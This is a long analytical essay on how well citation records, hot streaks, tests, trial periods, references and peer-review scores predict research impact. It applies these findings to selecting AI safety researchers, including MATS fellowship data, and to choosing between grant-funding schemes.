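A stable Q may reflect a physicist's circumstances rather than talent. A physicist who spends 30 years at a rich university, in a busy subfield, under a famous name, would also have a high and stable Q. Sinatra and colleagues accept that their mathematics would be the same in either case. They found that no single collaborator made much difference to a physicist's Q, but they don't know how much it depends on education, institution or the size of the research community. Comparing physicists' Q before and after they moved to a much richer or poorer institution would help to distinguish the institution's effect from the physicist's own.

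*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) disputes that talent is needed to explain the findings. It starts from an older model of cumulative advantage, in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them. That model doesn't fit the physicists' careers, but the article presents a revised version that it says could explain them.

The basic pattern has held up better than the explanation for it. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) refitted the Q model and got results for scientists consistent with the original ones. *Author Impact* (2020), a survey of ways to predict researchers' impact, criticises other forecasting methods for explaining too little and presents the Q model as an alternative. But a funder who wants to know whether a grant would be wasted on somebody with a low Q has to rely on the disputed part of the explanation.

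### Hot streaks

A constant Q also implies that a scientist's good papers are scattered at random through a career, but *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that they cluster. Among 20,040 scientists with at least 15 papers and 20 years of work, a scientist's two most-cited papers were consecutive 1.57 times as often as expected by chance. For someone with 50 papers, that raises the probability from 4% to about 6%.

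Liu and colleagues explain this with hot streaks. During a hot streak, a scientist's papers typically get more citations than usual, and afterwards citations per paper return to about their earlier level. The researchers estimate that 90% of scientists have at least one streak, and 68% of those have only one. The most common length is 3.7 years and the median is 4.8. Scientists don't write more papers during a streak.

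A streak was equally likely to start anywhere in a scientist's sequence of papers, so career stage could not predict when one would start. This also explains why the most-cited paper can come at any time. The 90% figure is less certain than the clustering, because the method is based on finding raised stretches in a smoothed record, and some of those occur by chance. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this.

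Hot streaks require a change to the Q model, but lasting differences between scientists remain, because those with a higher usual level also do better during their streaks. An estimate of Q now depends on when in a career the evaluator makes it. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues raised typical citations during a streak by a factor of 2.7, which would make a physicist with the median Q look like someone in the top 2% for a few years.

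That could mislead an evaluator badly. If 90% of scientists have a streak and the streak lasts a fifth of a career, nearly one in five is in a streak at any time. On these rough figures, almost nine in ten of the people who currently perform like the top 2% are in a streak and will drop back. Hiring them may still be worthwhile if the streak has years left, but much of it may be over by the time it shows up in citations.

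In a follow-up, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked for what comes before a streak. They grouped each scientist's papers into topics according to shared references, then measured how evenly the papers were spread over those topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) ÷ ln(n)

Here n is the number of papers and pᵢ is the share of them on topic i. Six papers on one topic give an H of 0, six papers on six topics give 1, and three papers on each of two topics give 0.39. Before his streak, Fenn worked on many subjects and had an H of 0.55. During it, he concentrated on the method that won him the Nobel Prize, and his H fell to 0.25.

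Scientists tended to explore more topics than usual before a streak, often in small teams, and to focus on fewer topics during it, in larger teams. A streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to start when exploration was followed by focus. It was less likely than usual when scientists explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without exploring first.

A 19.2% increase would raise a 10% chance to about 12%, so this is a weak basis for choosing people. Early success may also cause the narrowing, if scientists focus their work on something that has already begun to succeed. The topic they settled on was less likely to be the most cited of those they had tried, which is some evidence against this. But scientists may recognise a promising result long before anyone cites it.

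### Olympiads and narrow failures

Some signs appear before a research career begins. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students, and found that those who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of advancing mathematical knowledge later. Their Olympiad results did not just reflect academic reputation, since they had none yet.

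But contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. That is a third fewer citations per publication. People with the same talent can therefore have a lower Q because they had fewer opportunities, and an evaluator who treats Q as a measure of talent will underrate them.

Early failure is harder to interpret. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares young scientists who narrowly missed funding for an R01, a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with those who narrowly won it. Narrowly missing raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than ten percentage points. But those who narrowly missed and stayed published work with substantially more impact over the next ten years than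 the narrow winners.

If the weakest people left, the average of those who stayed would rise even if nobody improved. But if citations per paper are as unequal as Q is among physicists, removing the bottom 10% raises the average of the rest by only about 7%. Wang, Jones and Wang also concluded that such screening did not seem to explain the whole advantage, and that the setback itself appears to have improved the performance of those who persevered.

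This doesn't mean that funders should reject more people. If ten of every 100 applicants leave, and they would have done average work, the other 90 have to do 11% better to make up for the loss. The result is also consistent with the Dutch study, in which narrow winners later received more money, because researchers can have less money and still write papers that attract more citations.

### Early stars and adult stars

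*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on 34,839 top adult performers, including athletes, chess players and Nobel laureates, and concludes that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people. Among athletes, 82% of those who reach international level as juniors don't reach it as adults, and 72% of international-level adults had not reached that level as juniors.

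Suppose 100 juniors compete internationally and 18 of them do so again as adults. If those 18 are 28% of the adult group, that group has 64 members. The two groups together then contain 146 people, and 18 of them, or 12%, belong to both. The review's figure of nearly 90% different people comes from this calculation.

The calculation understates how informative early success is. In countries with good records, athletes who competed internationally as juniors have 49 times everyone else's odds of doing so as adults. If 18% of these juniors succeed, then about 1 in 225 of the others do. Most adult stars come from the second group only because it is much larger.

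Some of the review's other figures have a similar problem. It reports that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for income are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so the two groups would be 80% different even if every one of those children grew up to be in the top 5% for income.

More surprisingly, the review claims that the very best adult performers did worse early on than those just below them. It compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. In the early part of the 28 years before the award or nomination, the future laureates ranked lower by citations. In another comparison, 45 German Nobel laureates took longer to get their first professorship than 307 winners of Germany's highest science award who had no Nobel Prize.

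Differences like these are too small to identify individual future laureates. In science, laureates made slower early progress than runners-up, with a pooled difference of 0.41 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen laureate would have progressed more slowly than a randomly chosen runner-up about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Laureates had also worked or trained in more fields, both inside and outside science.

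### How selection creates and hides patterns

Looking only at successful people can make early achievement seem harmful even when it is unrelated to later success. Suppose half of all scientists do well early, half do well late, and the two are unrelated. Of 100 scientists, 25 do well at both times, 25 only early, 25 only late and 25 never. If a prize committee considers only the 75 who did well at least once, it will find that everyone without early success did well late, compared with half of those who did well early.

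Half of the 50 candidates who did well early also did well late. All 25 who did badly early did well late, because otherwise they wouldn't be candidates. So early success appears to predict later failure among the candidates, although it predicts nothing among scientists in general.

In reply to a related objection, Güllich and colleagues argue that early and later performance would not be negatively related if their results came only from comparing people within a narrow range of achievement or from regression to the mean. But selecting people for their combined early and late success can produce a negative relationship, as the example shows, and this may well have affected the chess data. The players who ranked in the world's top three had lower ratings at age 14 than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but there were only 24 players, and any who were weak at 14 must have improved enormously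 to be included.

Selection can also hide a real relationship. Suppose an early score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the top 10% by that score. Among the people hired, the correlation will be only about 0.23. This is range restriction, and an employer who sees just the second number may drop a useful test. Sinatra's main sample has a related weakness, since it leaves out everyone who stopped publishing within 20 years. Physicists whose first ten papers were better cited were slightly more likely to stay in academia, so some of the effect of early success is missing from the records of those who stayed. (The most-cited paper still fell at a random place when Sinatra and colleagues included everyone.)

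### What a short record can show

Most AI safety researchers have published far too few papers for anyone to estimate their Q well. Most authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection had only one paper. If that paper has five times the typical number of citations, the author's estimated Q is only about 1.3 times the median, based on the table above. Even this is optimistic, because the table assumes ten years of citations for each paper, and nearly all AI safety papers are younger than that.

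A researcher's first few papers may also share the same mentor, employer and supply of computing power. If those papers do well, the estimate of Q will include advantages that she loses when she moves. A typical hot streak also lasts four or five years, so it can cover all of a five-year record, leaving no earlier work to show that the researcher's usual level is lower.

Early signs can still be useful if evaluators remember how many people they are leaving out. Suppose a fellowship admits 30 of 1,000 applicants, and 20% of those admitted go on to do outstanding work, compared with 1% of those rejected. The program has chosen well, but it admitted six of the people who went on to do outstanding work and rejected about ten. It should therefore make it easy for people to reapply once they have more work to show.

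Researchers could test how well a short publication record predicts later citations in AI safety. They would need about 50 people with at least six papers each, and would compare citations to each person's first three papers with citations to the next three, counting over the same number of years for every paper. If the physicists' figures apply, the correlation between the average log citations of the two sets should be about 0.4. A larger sample could include people who changed both employer and collaborators after their third paper. If the correlation were much lower for them, citations to their early papers would mostly have reflected where they worked.

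## Choosing researchers: work samples, trial periods and references

A publication record takes years to build, and most people who apply for junior posts in AI safety don't have one, so employers use tests, interviews, trial periods and references. Nearly all the research on these methods measures success by supervisors' or mentors' ratings, which are a stand-in for impact.

### What predicts performance in ordinary jobs

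For two decades, the standard reference on selection methods was a table that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. It showed how strongly each of 19 methods correlated with job performance, a measure called predictive validity. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, came first. Structured interviews, in which all applicants answer the same planned questions, and tests of general mental ability were close behind.

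Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that most of these figures were too high. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), sets the old and new estimates side by side. The last column of this table gives the range that should cover 80% of workplaces.

| Method | 1998 | Revised | Range across workplaces |
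|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Much of the change comes from a mistake about range restriction. Correlations are weaker among people who have already been selected, so researchers scale them back up. They based the size of this correction on studies of applicants, where the employer had often used the test to decide whom to hire. But in about 80% of the studies they corrected, the people tested already had the job, and the employer had chosen them in some other way.

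If an employer hires the best 30% of applicants by a test, the spread of test scores among those hired is 52% of the spread among all applicants. Hiring the same share by an interview that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test reduces the spread only to 90%. In one summary of European studies of ability tests, the average correlation was 0.29. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.62, though 78% of the studies were of current employees. Sackett and colleagues kept the 0.40, without the correction for range restriction.

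The figure for work samples, by contrast, fell because newer studies found lower correlations. Newer data have also lowered the figure for ability tests again, to 0.23 in a summary of 113 studies from this century, perhaps because fewer of the jobs were in manufacturing.

Some critics think the revision goes too far, because range restriction can matter among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it matters when the employer hired at most 10% of applicants by a method very similar to the test, but they think such cases are rare. AI safety fellowships often accept 10% of applicants or fewer.

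Combining six methods raises validity to 0.61 on the revised figures, and leaving out the ability test lowers it only to 0.56. But these figures are correlations with supervisors' opinions of people in mostly ordinary jobs, and a supervisor may value reliability and good manners more than a discovery. If supervisors' opinions correlated at 0.6 with the logarithm of researchers' impact, and the errors were independent, a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 would correlate at only 0.25 with that logarithm.

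### How MATS chooses fellows

The most detailed evidence from AI safety is an analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of fellow selection at MATS, the mentoring program that led the most papers at the three main conferences. The analysis is unsigned and is not on MATS's website, and MATS does not appear to have confirmed it. The technical notes to one part, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mention a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to instruct Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system may well have done some of the work.

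The analysis also contains small errors. For example, it gives a figure of about 600 for applicants who reached the mentors, but its calculations include 791 from one track alone. Still, the outline matches what is known from elsewhere. The analysis implies an acceptance rate of 5.5%, and MATS gives about 4–7% on its own site. The figures are probably real, but nobody outside has checked them.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program. A language model screened them and then graded those who passed. For applicants who wanted to run experiments, research skills made up 50% of the composite score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Mentors reviewed the roughly 600 applicants who got through and ranked the ones they wanted, and about 120 people received offers.

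The analysis uses the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well a score separates two groups. If you pick one admitted and one rejected applicant at random, the AUC is the probability that the admitted one has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, another part of the analysis, examines a standard coding test that three earlier cohorts took. Applicants with high scores were more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, mentors rated the high scorers no better than the rest. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also considers education, relevant experience and, for the last two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence.

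| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by all features | The same, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 23% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% | 12% |

The last column is a standard correction, and it matters because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data. The model for the last two cohorts seems to have used nine features. Among 55 people, nine features that had nothing to do with performance would still appear to explain about 17% of the variation. The corrected figures for those two cohorts are equivalent to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3. (The analysis itself says that application features explain less than 25%, which its own table contradicts.)

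Some of the unexplained variation comes from the mentors. In a study that Sackett and colleagues cite, two supervisors' ratings of the same person in a complex job correlated at about 0.48. If mentors agree with each other about as much as those supervisors did, even a perfect measure of fellows' performance would explain only about 48% of the variation in one mentor's ratings.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Mentors score each fellow on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. If the four scores were unrelated, the figure would be closer to 25%. This may be a halo effect, in which a mentor's good general opinion of a fellow raises every score, but some fellows may really be better at all four.

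A selection method that predicts one measure of success may be useless for predicting another. MATS also grades the research plans that fellows write during the program. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the initials refer to these plans) reports that the grades had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, and almost none with whether fellows later published.

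### A test of research taste

Employers in AI safety often say they want research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. MATS tried to test it directly by having applicants read a fictional research scenario, propose explanations and decide what to investigate first.

*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that, among 393 applicants, the test and the composite score were about equally good at predicting which applicants mentors would rank, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. If they are independent, the combined AUC would be about 0.68.

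These applicants only started the program in summer 2026, so it is too early to know whether the test predicts good research. Mentors also seem to have known the results. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for cheating with AI scored as high as the top group, yet mentors ranked only three of them. If mentors used the results to decide whom to rank, that would partly explain why the test predicted their rankings.

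### Why a useful test can look useless

The evidence against the coding test is weaker than it seems, because mentors rated only the applicants who were admitted. Those admitted with low coding scores must usually have impressed reviewers in some other way. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes one such applicant, who scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently near the bottom, and had no machine learning experience. An essay on a research idea seems to have earned the applicant an interview, which led to a place with OpenAI's safety team.

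Suppose reviewers admit the 10% of applicants who make the best overall impression, and this impression correlates 0.4 with coding scores and 0.5 with later performance. If coding scores correlate 0.2 with performance among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted will be only 0.04. The coding test would look useless even though it helps to pick better people from the full applicant pool.

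A correlation of 0.3 among all applicants would still show up as 0.16 among fellows. The average correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.06. So the coding test is probably not a strong predictor of mentors' ratings, but it could be a mildly useful one. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. That is reasonable if something better can take its place, but the data don't show that doing so without a replacement would improve admissions.

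The same problem affects the comparison with an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly run one group of mentors at MATS, gave applicants a five-hour engineering task. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the composite had a correlation of 0.05 with the task results (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26), but only 87 people completed the task, and they had already passed several rounds of selection.

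Organizers of a student fellowship on effective altruism at Yale noticed that some people they had barely admitted later became very active in the group. For four rounds of the fellowship between 2019 and 2020, they compared applicants' interview rankings with their later involvement and found correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. They stopped recommending that other groups be selective.

One critic pointed out that height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players, though teams are right to choose tall ones. The organizers replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so range restriction could not explain everything. That is fair, but each round had at most about 17 fellows. The confidence interval for the autumn 2019 round runs from −0.37 to 0.69, which is wide enough to include a better predictor than any in Sackett's table.

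Organizers at the London School of Economics (LSE) reported a more encouraging result, but their reported significance level implies that there were only about ten fellows. Applicants' total scores explained about 35% of the variation in how well they did in the fellowship, and the six parts of the score, used as separate predictors, explained 69%. The 69% is close to meaningless, because with ten people, six scores with no predictive value would be expected to explain about two thirds of the variation.

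One LSE finding does agree with the much larger studies of ordinary jobs. The organizers interviewed applicants in groups of four to six and scored them as they discussed an article and worked on problems together. These scores predicted how well fellows contributed to later discussions, while the written answers did not. The interview was in effect a work sample, since the fellowship consisted largely of discussions.

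Neither group was selecting researchers, and the Yale group measured involvement in a student society. A sample of about 15 fellows is usually too small to show whether a selection method works. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence takes about 85 people, and more if they have already been through selection.

### What employers trust

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they want to hire. They most valued having worked with a candidate directly, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, and considered this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. References from professors were of little use because, as one interviewee put it, every professor says their students are brilliant.

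They said they are so cautious because few senior people have time to supervise anyone. Organizations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and a bad hire takes up time they can't spare. Many wanted to watch candidates for longer, since three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close guidance. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them see four or five times as many people.

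Nobody has checked the interviewees' opinions against how the people hired turned out. MATS also runs the kind of program that the interviewees say they rely on, so it has an interest in the answer. But the interviewees bear the consequences of their hiring decisions, and a colleague who has watched someone work for a year has seen far more of their work than any test can show.

In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who did not. According to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows in an earlier cohort who had such a referee later got ratings about a third of a point higher, out of ten. Knowing about the referee did not improve predictions once reviewers' scores were taken into account. But both comparisons are based only on where referees work, not on what they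 wrote, which is the part employers say they value.

A referee's opinion is most useful when the employer knows how that referee describes other people, since a mentor who calls someone "excellent" may say the same of everyone. The interviewees suggested that fellows leave with a standard evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS already asks for something similar when people apply. According to its *Winter 2026* page, it sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for letters. To make the answers comparable, the form could ask how many people the referee has supervised and where the candidate ranks among them. Given the halo effect, an overall ranking may be about as informative as separate scores for the four qualities.

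### What better selection is worth

How much effort selection deserves depends on how unequal researchers are and how well anyone can predict it. Suppose an employer takes the 5% of applicants with the highest scores, and σ for impact is 1.5. By the formula for the predictable part of inequality, the average impact of those chosen, compared with that of all applicants, is

Φ(1.5ρ − 1.645) ÷ 0.05

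With ρ = 0.3, this is 2.3 times the average, and with ρ = 0.5 it is 3.7 times. Ten people chosen by the better method would be expected to achieve as much as 16 chosen by the worse one. If impact is only as unequal as career citations (σ = 0.87), the multiples are 1.7 and 2.3, and the ten would be expected to achieve as much as about 14.

These gains are large enough to justify a lot of testing, but trial periods are expensive. MATS gives fellows in its autumn 2026 cohort $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing power, as well as housing, meals and travel. Without those extras, a four-week trial at that rate costs about $12,000 and a twelve-week one costs $36,000. Four-week trials for all 2,200 applicants would cost over $26 million. Employers therefore have to reject most applicants by cheaper methods and can use trials only for finalists.

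A trial can still be worthwhile at that stage. Suppose four finalists look equally good on paper, σ among them is 1.3, and a twelve-week trial has a ρ of 0.5. The finalist who does best in the trial has 1.8 times the expected impact of one picked at random. The employer could instead use the same total number of weeks to try twelve people for four weeks each. If all twelve are equally promising, the shorter trials do better as long as their ρ is above about 0.3. With a ρ of 0.4, the person who does best has 2.1 times the expected impact of one picked at random.

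The dispute between the interviewees is therefore about how much of what matters is visible in four weeks. Coding ability and speed probably are visible, but the ability to choose a good problem without help may not be, because a four-week project usually starts with a problem somebody else has chosen. A short trial may be better for hiring people to run experiments, and a long one for hiring somebody to lead a new research agenda. No one seems to have published an estimate of ρ for either kind of trial in AI safety.

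### Who can take part

Finding supervisors for trials may be harder than finding the money. If each candidate needs half a day of supervision per week, twelve four-week trials take 24 days of senior researchers' time. A large company can spread that over several teams. In an organization with two senior researchers, one of them would lose more than a month of work to fill one post, so the organization is likely to hire someone it already knows.

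Selection also places demands on candidates. The applicant who wrote about applying to MATS spent 35 to 40 hours on it, over half of them on essays for nine groups of mentors, eight of which said no. The applicant thought a better-planned application would take about 24 hours, including six to prepare for interviews. If 600 people each spend the other 18 hours and are never interviewed, their time adds up to more than five years of full-time work. The applicant had a few days to accept the offer, and gave up a place on a master's course.

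A recent graduate can take a four-week trial more easily than someone with children, a mortgage or a work visa tied to an employer. Employers say they need experienced researchers most, but these researchers are also the least likely to leave a job for a trial. A paid work sample that takes a weekend may be the most an employer can reasonably ask of them. MATS runs a residency aimed at experienced researchers and invites shortlisted applicants to an interview or a paid work test.

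References take very little effort to check, but they favour people who already have contacts in the field. In the MATS data, 250 of the 2,203 applicants had a referee at an AI safety organization. Mentors ranked 49 of those 250, along with about 140 applicants who had no such referee. An employer who required a recommendation from inside the field would therefore have excluded about three quarters of the applicants whom mentors wanted.

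Relying on contacts also makes it harder for the field to correct its opinions of people, because someone who gets a good job through a well-known mentor will probably do well even if the mentor is bad at judging talent. To test whether mentors choose well, a program could reserve ten places in each cohort for a lottery among applicants who pass a basic test but whom no mentor has ranked. If those fellows did about as well as the rest, as judged by people who did not know how they got in, mentors' choices would be adding little.

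## Choosing projects and grants when results are very unequal

An employer can set a candidate a task or watch her work for a month, but a funder usually has only a written plan and the opinions of a few experts who have read it. If a few grants will produce most of the value, the funder has to decide how far to trust those opinions. The best evidence on their reliability comes from medical grants and machine learning papers, and it measures success mostly by citations.

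### Do review scores predict results?

The largest study is Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* It covers 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Review panels had given each application a percentile score, with 0 as the best. Papers from the median grant received 116 citations, while the mean was 291 per grant.

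Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar records. Grants with scores about ten points worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. So the reviewers had noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show. The scores were most informative among the best-rated applications.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better), the range where the NIH now makes most of its difficult choices. If you pick one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited one has the better score only 54% of the time. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Only grants with a score of 2 or better clearly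 stood out, and 17% of those with a perfect 0 were never cited.

People often cite these two papers against each other, but both can be right. When results are very unequal, a score can explain almost none of the variation and still be worth using. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each point of score is worth 9.6 citations. If the average grant gets about 290, as in the full data, grants scored near 0 get about twice as many citations as those scored near 20. Choosing the best-scored tenth of these grants over a random tenth would raise expected citations by roughly a quarter. (The true gain may be smaller, because Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for the year of the award.)

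Scores predict so little partly because reviewers disagree. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH review process and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported agreement of 0.08 among individual reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion raised agreement within a panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels stayed at about zero.

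The experiment was a hard test of agreement, because all the applications had eventually won NIH funding and may have differed little in quality. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found moderate reliability, between 0.50 and 0.65, in 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement in a European fellowship scheme. Only 3% of the disagreement in the Norwegian reviews came from some reviewers consistently scoring higher or lower than others, so correcting for harsh reviewers would achieve little.

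Adding reviewers helps more, but not by much. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an Austrian funder where a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.26. By the standard formula, the average of three such scores has a reliability of 0.51, and of ten, 0.78. If ρ is 0.30 with three reviewers, it would be about 0.37 with ten. With σ = 1.5, the expected impact of the highest-scoring 10% would then rise from 2.0 to 2.3 times the average. A funder that accepts one proposal in ten would need seven more reviews per proposal, or 70 per grant.

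### Can reviewers only screen?

A popular summary of this research is that reviewers can screen out weak proposals but can't rank strong ones. The main evidence for it comes from NeurIPS, which in 2014 and 2021 sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees in 2021 disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. They also estimated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

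| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (only those chosen for talks or special mention) | 89% | 8% |
| 16% | 63% | 25% |
| 23% (actual) | 51% | 35% |
| 34% | 43% | 35% |

By contrast, the other committee would have accepted only 15% of the rejected papers. This difference arises because most papers are rejected, so it doesn't show that reviewers recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would overturn 77% of each other's acceptances and 23% of each other's rejections. The real committees overturned about a third fewer of each. The same caution applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, in which pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for about 81% of the poorer applications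 but only about a third of the best.

The citation data are better evidence. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with later citations and found a correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted ones. Part of this gap is due to range restriction: accepted papers all have high scores, which lowers the correlation. If reviewers were equally good at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower than that, but only just outside the margin of error.

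Reviewers may be worse at ranking strong work because weak proposals often have a flaw that any expert can see, such as a missing control group, while strong proposals differ mainly in how important their results will be. At NeurIPS in 2014, the two committees' quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, but their ratings of potential impact, which matters most to funders, had a correlation of only 0.27. Yet the impact ratings predicted the citations of accepted papers slightly better than the quality scores did.

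The NIH data fit the popular summary less well. Panels there did best at the very top, and Li and Agha found no sign that scores helped screen out rarely cited work once they accounted for applicants' records. But nearly all the applications they studied had won funding, so we can learn little from the study about hopeless ones. Funders can probably rely on reviewers to reject proposals with clear flaws and, perhaps, to recognise a very few outstanding ones. They should trust the ranking of those in between much less.

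### A few large grants or many small ones

The case for a few large grants is that the best proposals are worth much more than the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) adds that some research needs expensive shared equipment, and that small groups may lack the mix of people that new ideas require.

Whether a funder should concentrate money depends on how good the projects are and how much each would gain from more money. Suppose a funder has ten proposals, and quadrupling a grant doubles what the project achieves. Giving the whole budget to one proposal then beats an equal split only if the funder expects that proposal to be at least 3.2 times as good as the average. With σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, the expected value of the highest-scoring proposal is about 2.6 times the average, so an equal split does better. The best split gives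 each project money in proportion to the square of its expected value, so a proposal that looks twice as good gets four times as much.

Studies of grant size suggest diminishing returns. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants of Canadian university researchers with four measures of their success over four years, including citations to their most-cited article. Researchers with more money did slightly better, but achieved less per dollar. Those who also had a grant from a second federal agency did no better than those without one. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a study of centres of excellence, describes earlier evidence on project size as fairly limited. It also mentions that an effective research group may need at least five to eight people.

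The Canadian study only observed how much money each researcher had, and researchers with large grants may do more expensive research. Many AI safety projects also have a minimum cost. If an experiment needs $200,000 of computing power, giving $100,000 each to two teams may produce nothing. But for a researcher who mainly needs a salary, the first year's pay probably matters much more than doubling it.

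Spreading the money across more grants also makes the funder more likely to support at least one exceptional project. If one proposal in a hundred is exceptional and nobody can tell which, ten grants have a 10% chance of including one and a hundred grants have a 63% chance. Making more grants makes the results less erratic, but it doesn't raise the expected value per grant.

### A lottery above a quality bar

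If reviewers can't rank the good proposals, a funder could ask them only which proposals are good enough to fund, then choose among those by lottery. Fang and Casadevall have proposed this for the NIH. It would save reviewers' time, but *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) argues that it would mainly save applicants' time.

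In the model, researchers have ideas of differing value, and each decides how much work to put into a proposal. A strong proposal is easier to write for a good idea than for a bad one, so the funder can use proposals to tell them apart. As grants become scarcer, researchers with good ideas have to work harder to stand out, and most of that work does not benefit science. In a lottery, they put in less effort because they only need to qualify, and a chance at a grant is worth less than a grant. The net gain per funded project then depends on how many proposals qualify, regardless of how many win.

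The model is less useful here because its best idea is worth only four times as much as its worst. The table below shows what happens if reviewers can rank proposals perfectly. The first row uses Gross and Bergstrom's own values, and the second keeps their assumptions about costs but gives the value of ideas a log-normal distribution with σ = 1.5.

| Value of ideas | Competition that funds the top 15% | Lottery among the top 45% |
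|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 | 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18 | 0.66 − 0.38 = 0.28 |
| Log-normal, median 1 | 13.9 − 2.6 = 11.4 | 6.3 − 0.5 = 5.7 |

Each cell gives the net value per grant awarded, which is the average value of a funded project minus the value of the research that applicants gave up to write proposals. The second row is rounded. The lottery wins easily when ideas are fairly equal in value and loses badly when they are very unequal.

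Real reviewers are far from perfect, which narrows the gap. With ρ = 0.3, the top 15% by score would be worth only a third more on average than the top 45%, before subtracting the effort of writing proposals. So very unequal results don't rule out a lottery, but they make it important to know whether reviewers can identify the best proposals. If they can, a lottery that ignores their judgment would lose a lot of impact.

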